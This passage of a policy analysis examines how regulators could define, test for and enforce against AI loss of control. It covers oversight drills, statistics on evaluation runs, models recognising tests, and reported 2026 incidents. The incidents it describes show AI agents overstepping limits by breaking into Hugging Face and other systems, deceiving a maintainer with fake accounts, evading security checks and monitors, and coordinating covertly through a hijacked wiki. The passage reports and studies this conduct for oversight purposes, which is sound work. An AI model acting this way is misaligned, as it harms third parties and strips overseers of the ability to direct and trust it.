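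Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazardous conditions, such as an agent having more permissions than its task requires or acting faster than its overseers can detect and intervene. They also searched companies' published documents for gaps in the chain of command. They found an executive who may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody named as having authority to pause or restrict that use, or as responsible for the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Because they worked only from public documents and modelled a generic developer, companies may well have assigned these jobs internally. A regulator could easily close this gap by asking companies who holds each job.

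Casper and Mindermann list system safety assessment and loss-of-control risk assessment as separate research priorities, but hazard analysis treats them as largely the same task. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, takes a view similar to that of hazard analysis and calls for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it".

### A rule an inspector could apply

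Carlucci and colleagues turn each hazard into a constraint. For speed, the time that overseers need to detect and intervene must be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity" for any action that matters to safety. This can't be a legal rule as it stands, because it compares a time with a speed. An inspector needs to compare two times:

D + I < H

Here *D* is the time from the agent's action until the company detects it, *I* is the further time needed to stop or undo the action, and *H* is the time from the action until serious harm can no longer be prevented. The rule would apply to a list of actions, such as deleting customer data, changing access rights or sending files outside the company. If an action failed the test, the agent would need approval before taking it. Carlucci and colleagues similarly propose slowing the agent down or holding its output until the overseers catch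 up.

Suppose an agent deletes a database five minutes into a two-hour session. Public documents from AI companies describe monitoring after a session ends, with human review about 30 minutes later, so *D* is 145 minutes. If restoring the data takes another 10 minutes and the company keeps backups for a week, the action passes easily. If the agent instead sends customers' records to an outside address, *H* may be only a few seconds, and the action fails. The company would have to block such transfers until someone approved them.

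The inspector could measure *D* and *I* with unannounced drills, using harmless files and the agent's account. If 59 drills at random times all succeeded, the inspector could be 95% confident that oversight fails less than 5% of the time under similar conditions. The drills can run without the model, so a model that behaves differently when tested can't distort the result. The regulator should write the list of actions, because a company could otherwise leave out those it was likely to fail.

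A rule on excess permissions would be even simpler. The inspector would compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used in the past month, and ask the company to justify or remove the unused ones.

Neither rule requires a finding about the model's intentions. The cost scale doesn't either, since $2 billion of damage is Bounded whether a hidden goal or a software fault caused it. This is a considerable advantage over SB 53's category of deceptive incidents, which requires such a finding.

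However, ignoring intentions also limits what a drill can prove. An agent that was trying to escape might disguise the transfer, which would make *D* much longer than in any drill. Passing the drills is therefore good evidence only that the controls work against mistakes and open disobedience, though failing them is still strong evidence that control is inadequate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

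### Gradual handover

Loss of control can also happen slowly and without disobedience. Barrett and colleagues describe active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They also contrast a quick takeover with a gradual build-up of weaknesses. A gradual loss can still be active, since a system could secretly acquire resources over several years.

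The cost scale can include slow harm if someone can price it. One of the 12 scenarios is an email assistant that makes people more anxious and distrustful over several years. Stix and colleagues assumed that it would raise the rate of anxiety disorders among American adults by one percentage point, or 2.74 million people, at an extra medical cost of $2,305 each. That comes to about $6.3 billion a year, enough to count as Bounded. People took years to notice the pattern, but nothing in the scenario suggests that they lost the ability to switch the assistant off. The scenario therefore receives a severity grade without evidence of a loss of control.

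The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Stix and colleagues go further and argue that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. This is doubtful when people hand over control gradually. The model in the earlier hospital example, which nobody dares to switch off, may be working as its designers intended.

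Hazard analysis handles that case better. Another of Carlucci and colleagues' eight hazards is a deployment that creates dependencies preventing a safe shutdown. An inspector could require the hospital to run without the model for a day each year and record which services failed. A hospital that could not run without the model would have lost practical control of it, however well the model performed.

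Oversight can also weaken through many small, sensible decisions. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that removes monitoring rules because they have never caught anything, grants exceptions to its limits on permissions, and keeps the same number of reviewers while agents write more code. No single decision looks dangerous, and a published safety framework could remain accurate throughout. To detect this drift, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report how much activity they monitor, how long they take to respond to alerts, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions exist and how old they are. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would receive the full data in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that this drift is happening; doing so would require companies'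 internal records.

These checks work best within one organisation. Barrett and colleagues do not fully address systems that have no single controller, and a society that gradually hands over decisions may be such a system. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same model and each passes its annual drill by borrowing staff from its neighbours. The hospitals could not all switch the model off on the same day, even though each had passed.

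## Testing models for signs of loss of control

Drills reveal little about an agent that hides what it is doing, so evaluators also test the models themselves. They mainly check whether a model can work for a long time without help, whether it can speed up AI research, and whether it tends to deceive people or resist correction.

### What the indicators measure

METR measures a model's capability to work alone with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. METR also publishes a time horizon for 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that this figure is always much shorter and is more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. For loss of control, the 50% figure may matter more, because a model that tries to escape needs to succeed only once. Escape is more feasible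 for a model with a long time horizon, but a long time horizon does not indicate that the model would try.

Testers can also measure a model's ability to do AI research by giving it research tasks. But the thresholds companies set for this ability are often based on how fast their models are improving, which depends on their staff and computing power as well.

Deception and resistance to correction are propensities, and test results about propensities are harder to apply to ordinary use than results about capabilities. A model that copies itself to another machine once in a test can do so again wherever it has the same tools and access. But if a model deceives its overseer in 2% of test runs, that rate describes only the situations the testers chose. The rate might be zero when honest work is enough to finish a task and 50% when it is not. Nobody can list all the situations a general-purpose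 model will meet, or know how often each will arise, so nobody can calculate the average rate in ordinary use. UK AISI, which has done many such tests, calls finding out whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

METR tried to cover both in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's summary, which groups the findings under "means", "motive" and "opportunity", terms that correspond closely to capability, propensity and affordance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

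### An attack during a test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its staff deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI found that in ten of the 122 runs, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its own model, Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs, which leaves one in the 79 runs of the other models.

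UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that the victims trust. The model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the code was never accepted and that AISI has found no evidence of harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", while AISI acknowledged that its own choices in setting up the test had partly enabled it.

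Even this conduct would probably fall outside California's category of deceptive incidents, because Mythos 5 deceived a stranger and not its developer.

### Replaying the run

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If the model had reasonably mistaken a real person for a simulated one, better information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run for AISI to test this explanation.

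During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary to keep the model from running out of working memory. The researchers produced such a summary of the work up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. The model then resumed its task, while another AI system simulated the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

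With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

A lack of information cannot explain these results. The last figure is uncertain because, with only 25 runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also point out that a person would usually give such an order in the task instructions rather than in a summary of earlier work, so Mythos 5 might obey more often in normal use.

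Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though less strongly. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued attacking in conditions where they answered that this would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

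Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions and finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they do not know how the models were trained.

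A developer therefore cannot measure this propensity by asking a model which actions are wrong, because Mythos 5 would have passed such a test and still attacked. Reading the model's reasoning is a better method, but it is not reliable. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's invalid reasoning made it look acceptable.

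### One model, several attack rates

To test whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

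The results for Mythos 5 vary widely between settings.

| Setting | What counted | Mythos 5's rate |
|---|---|---|
| July test, on the real internet | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Replay with 16 clarifications | Continuing the attack, including preparing for it | 25 of 25 runs (100%) |
| The same replay, with an instruction not to attack | Continuing the attack, including preparing for it | 3 of 25 runs (12%) |
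| 100 simulated exercises | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of runs |

Some of this variation comes from counting different things, and much of the rest probably comes from where each run started. In the replays, the model had already planned an attack and was about to carry it out, whereas most runs in the July test never reached that point. None of the four figures is the model's true attack rate. A regulator that required developers to keep the rate below 15% would also have to specify the setting, since Mythos 5 could pass in one and fail in another. All four settings are hacking exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to other work.

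A low attack rate can also have different causes. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly referred to harm or to the limits of the exercise. The reasoning of GPT-5.5, and of Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not attack, mostly referred to practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a measured rate of zero, but GPT-5.5's rate seems more likely to rise in a setting where attacking is easier.

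### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs in the simulated exercises, so its attack rate there is probably below 1%. GPT-5.5 had 500 clean runs, which lowers the limit to 0.6%. Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so we can't tell from this test whether it attacks more often than Opus 5.5.

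To show that the attack rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without an attack. A single attack would raise the number required to about 47,000. Järviniemi and colleagues used 3,100 runs to compare attack rates across all eight models. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a widely used model. If a company's agents carried out a million comparable tasks a day, that rate would mean 100 attacks a day.

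The formula also assumes that each run provides new information. Opus 5.5's 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If the model always responded the same way to a given exercise, the repeats would add nothing, and the limit would be 3% instead of 1%. The true limit is probably between the two. A developer could easily reach 30,000 runs by repeating a few scenarios, but would learn very little about how the model behaves in scenarios it had not tried.

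The tests have to resemble real use. If a model completed a million runs of a hacking exercise without misbehaving, evaluators still could not infer an upper limit on how often it would mislead its overseers while managing a company's accounts.

### When a model recognises the test

A test that closely resembles real use can still mislead if the model can detect the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The model may recognise that its behaviour is being tested and behave better than usual, so the test understates the danger. If the model treats its surroundings as simulated, it may take less care because no real people would be harmed, and the test may then overstate the danger.

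Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a behaviour test in only 2% of the simulated exercises. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it called it an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted the idea in some cases, but the difference suggests that counting spontaneous remarks can miss many cases where a model recognises a test. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less and mentioned much more often that they might be in a behaviour test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the decline in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

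GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32%, by contrast, may be higher than it would be on the real internet, because in 89% of runs the model's output correctly described its tool results as fabricated. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. OpenAI's system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

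Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but does not mistake real work for a test. Of 300 clean runs, only 30 show how it ordinarily behaves, so testers can only put an upper limit of 10% on its failure rate, instead of 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 300,000 clean runs. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough. Testers cannot solve this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because it may recognise others without saying so.

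Some developers reply that newer models' better test results reflect real improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains the better results. Both could be contributing, and a model that says it is being tested may also have behaved well for other reasons. But to show real improvement, the developer needs evidence from runs that the model does not recognise as tests, and those are becoming rarer.

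Testers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the traffic from its employees' use of its coding agent, and AISI is working on more convincing simulations. Tests based on real work should have fewer of the oddities that let a model recognise a test. But models are getting better at recognising tests, and it is unclear whether testers can keep up.

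Even with both replies, tests that find no signs of loss of control are not conclusive. UK AISI reached a similar view after earlier tests in which neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research. It called the result encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Misbehaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. A model's claim that nothing is real is a weak reason to dismiss an attack it makes in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also wrote this about a real person. OpenAI has reported that talk of being in a simulation appears in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation. This seems right, though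 how often a model misbehaves in simulations may still be a poor guide to how often it does so in use.

### A threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and neither depends on whether a model misbehaves. First, the company must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

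Anthropic first relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that the risk from automated research was low. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Tests of models on research tasks have also become less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best tests of this kind had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

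In that August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

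METR carried out this review as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The main measure was a combined score from many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

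The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate may or may not have doubled. The answer also depends on how one reads the second condition. Suppose the rate is 1.9 times its earlier level. If only the increase caused by AI counts, and AI caused 80% of it, then AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. If AI only has to be the main cause, the full 1.9 counts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

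Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a description of what makes research faster could help competitors speed up their own. METR still published its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

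The study had other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A regulator with legal powers to demand the evidence would not depend on a company's goodwill. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the study but wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

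### Expected progress and observed progress

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

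There is a good case for acting on expectations, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after it has lasted for some time, and a company needs time to prepare safeguards. Waiting for firm evidence also becomes riskier if research is getting faster, since more progress happens during the wait. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than observations, because they depend on forecasts that the company makes and can keep private. A company under commercial pressure could delay the decision for months by forecasting slightly slower progress, and it would be hard to prove that the forecast was dishonest.

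A doubling in the speed of research is also a poor measure of loss of control. Faster research leaves overseers less time to study each model before the next one arrives, and it can be a sign that people are handing more of the work to AI. But a company could double its speed while its staff still checked every important change, or lose control of an agent while research progressed at the usual pace. The measure is more useful for deciding when a company should examine its oversight more closely than for judging whether that oversight works.

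### Other companies' thresholds

Other companies have chosen different indicators. The table includes the 2025 versions of three companies' frameworks, which may have changed since.

| Company | Threshold | Kind of measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate | Speed of a company's research | An agent that escapes while research continues at its usual pace |
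| OpenAI, Critical level (2025) | Fully automated AI research, shown for example by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Research capability and speed | Loss of control of a model that is poor at AI research |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Enough situational awareness and stealth that the company cannot rule out a model seriously undermining human control | Capability | Dependence on an obedient model that nobody dares to switch off |
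| xAI (2025) | A dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark | Propensity | A model that openly refuses to stop |

xAI's number is the easiest to check and probably the least informative about control. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it says when someone asks it neutrally. This is relevant, because a model that lies to its overseers is harder to control. But a model could lie in 49% of these tests and still meet xAI's limit. The benchmark also compares statements with other statements, whereas the danger in the AISI replays came from a difference between the models' statements and their actions. A model that scored perfectly on MASK could still attack a stranger's software.

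Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to loss of control as the European code defines it, because it concerns the ability to undermine human control. A model reaches the first level when the company cannot rule out that the model would seriously undermine control without additional safeguards. It reaches the second when the company cannot rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's behaviour and reasoning. Neither level is numerical, so the company still has to decide which test results would meet it.

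A regulator could ask testers to measure the second level. They would instruct a model to complete a forbidden but harmless task without the monitor noticing, and count how often it succeeded. Because the testers ask the model to evade the monitor, the result does not depend on whether it would try to do so unprompted. If the monitor caught all of 300 varied and serious attempts, the model's chance of evading it under those conditions would probably be below 1%. A model could still invalidate the result by deliberately performing badly, so the testers would need other evidence that it was trying.

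## The 2026 agent break-ins and the first European enforcement

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Neither company had intended to attack a real target. In response, the European Commission used its new powers under the AI Act to question both companies and is now considering formal cases. The dispute is about whether these events were losses of control and whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

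### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to May. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, and on 26 May one agent reached the internet from a test environment that should have prevented it. An internal team noticed both problems late that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

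On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service, but the people in charge of the response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and were exchanging messages again.

From 10 July, the agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers to the test they were taking. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The Next Web reports that much of this took 13 hours. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to an earlier statement by OpenAI (2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI says the events did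 not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced the attack without knowing who was responsible and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and began stopping the test runs. It connected the two events the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

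An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Both models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products.

The test's difficulty gave the agents a reason to look elsewhere for answers. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Some agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT would do the same.

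### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and a different model was responsible in each case.

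Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it collected there to get further into that company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

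The models had instructions to attack an invented target and were told that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

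Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first evidence. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident had happened in April.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and reports that no model deliberately tried to escape. This fairly describes how the models got onto the internet, but explains their behaviour there less convincingly. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target, and in the UK institute's later replays, Mythos 5 continued an attack even with correct information.

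### Whether humans lost control

The European code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and losing any one of these abilities is enough. OpenAI could still modify or withdraw its research model, which it deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Its ability to direct the agents is much more doubtful, because they abandoned their assigned tasks to attack a company unrelated to those tasks, and restored their message channel within days of losing it.

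Shutdown is harder to judge. Neither company has described an agent resisting a stop command, and OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, but a company won't stop a run if it doesn't know that anything is wrong. The inspection rule discussed earlier measures this problem by requiring that detection and intervention together take less time than serious harm takes to occur. OpenAI would have failed the rule by a wide margin, because its security alert came nine days after the agents obtained Hugging Face credentials, and much of the damage had taken 13 hours.

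OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may perform worse on an unfamiliar one. The company also now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

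The OpenAI case probably meets the European definition because the company could not reliably direct its agents. Anthropic's cases fit the definition less well because its models pursued the goal they had been given, their instructions set no limits on where they could look, and the company stopped the tests as soon as it found a problem. Still, it is hard to describe a model as reliably under direction if it recognises a real victim and continues.

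The European Commission's own page on its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on the AI Act, records a special meeting on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". This agenda description has no legal effect, but it will make it awkward for the Commission to argue later that no control was lost.

### The harm thresholds

California's SB 53 uses different tests, one of which is whether a model evaded its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did, because they got around measures designed to keep them off the internet. The Claude models had little to evade, because they used a connection that Anthropic and Irregular had left open. Both companies' models probably met another of the law's tests, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

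The harm was far too small to count as a catastrophe under the statute. Neither company has reported a death, an injury or losses anywhere near $1 billion. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm, and after July OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a more damaging break-in.

Because nobody was hurt, California law could plausibly require a report only under the category for models that deceive their developer. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The evasion would also have to be evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's Office of Emergency Services considers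 the event below the reporting threshold.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July and named the Hugging Face break-in as an example, but the bill might not have required a report of it either. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says the bill's reporting duty covers sabotaged shutdown commands, hidden actions and loss-of-control scenarios, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents started in a structured test and then left it, so the exception may have applied. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew about the break-in.

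### A serious incident under European rules

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of Union laws that protect fundamental rights. Stolen credentials and code do not obviously qualify. The best argument that they do would concern property or personal data, but Anthropic does not specify whether the rows of live data in the database were about people.

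The code adds cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the break-ins better. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes deadlines of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. The notification does not show that the Act required one, because a cautious company might report an event it thinks falls outside the rules.

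Because the deadline is only five days, the choice of starting date matters a great deal. If the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, it ended on 25 July. If the outage and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems already counted as a breach on 5 July, when the company opened a security incident, a report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

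The German wiki in The Next Web's headline was a separate case with even less visible harm. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant website for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September and called it misalignment. The Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. Nothing was stolen, so neither of the two deadlines clearly applied. A regulator trying to detect loss of control early would find two months of secret coordination between agents more useful to know about than many ordinary data thefts.

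The table applies several of the definitions to the two July disclosures.

| Definition | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| European code: loss of control | Probably, because OpenAI could not reliably direct them | Arguable for Opus 4.7, weaker for the others |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 wording: no clear path to regaining control | No | No |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill: any of seven behaviours | Yes, they operated beyond their intended scope | Probably, for the same reason |
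| SB 53: evading the developer's control | Yes | Probably not |
| SB 53: harm large enough for a catastrophe | No | No |
| SB 53: reportable incident | Only if it counts as deception, and the state office thinks it falls short | Probably not |
| AI Act: serious incident | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless the data concerned people |
| European code: cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the code applies to the test | Possibly, if the code applies to the test |

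### The requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, after both companies had stopped the tests. Two days earlier, senior Commission officials had responded to the break-ins by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

News reports date the Commission's first requests to either August or October, apparently because they refer to different requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which is consistent with Mätzler's date of 24 August. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The safety questions covered how companies protect their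 models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The requests about the break-ins came later. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency dispatch, reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Virkkunen spoke about requests that day and again on 14 October. The subjects she listed closely match those of August, so her speeches do not show that enforcement began in October. Constantin also cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office made formal requests because it found the documents insufficient.

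According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, a Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The effect on the EU matters because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, and an attack confined to American companies would be harder to fit into that definition.

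On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or supplying incomplete information, so it could win a case on that ground even if it lost the dispute about testing.

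### The research exemption

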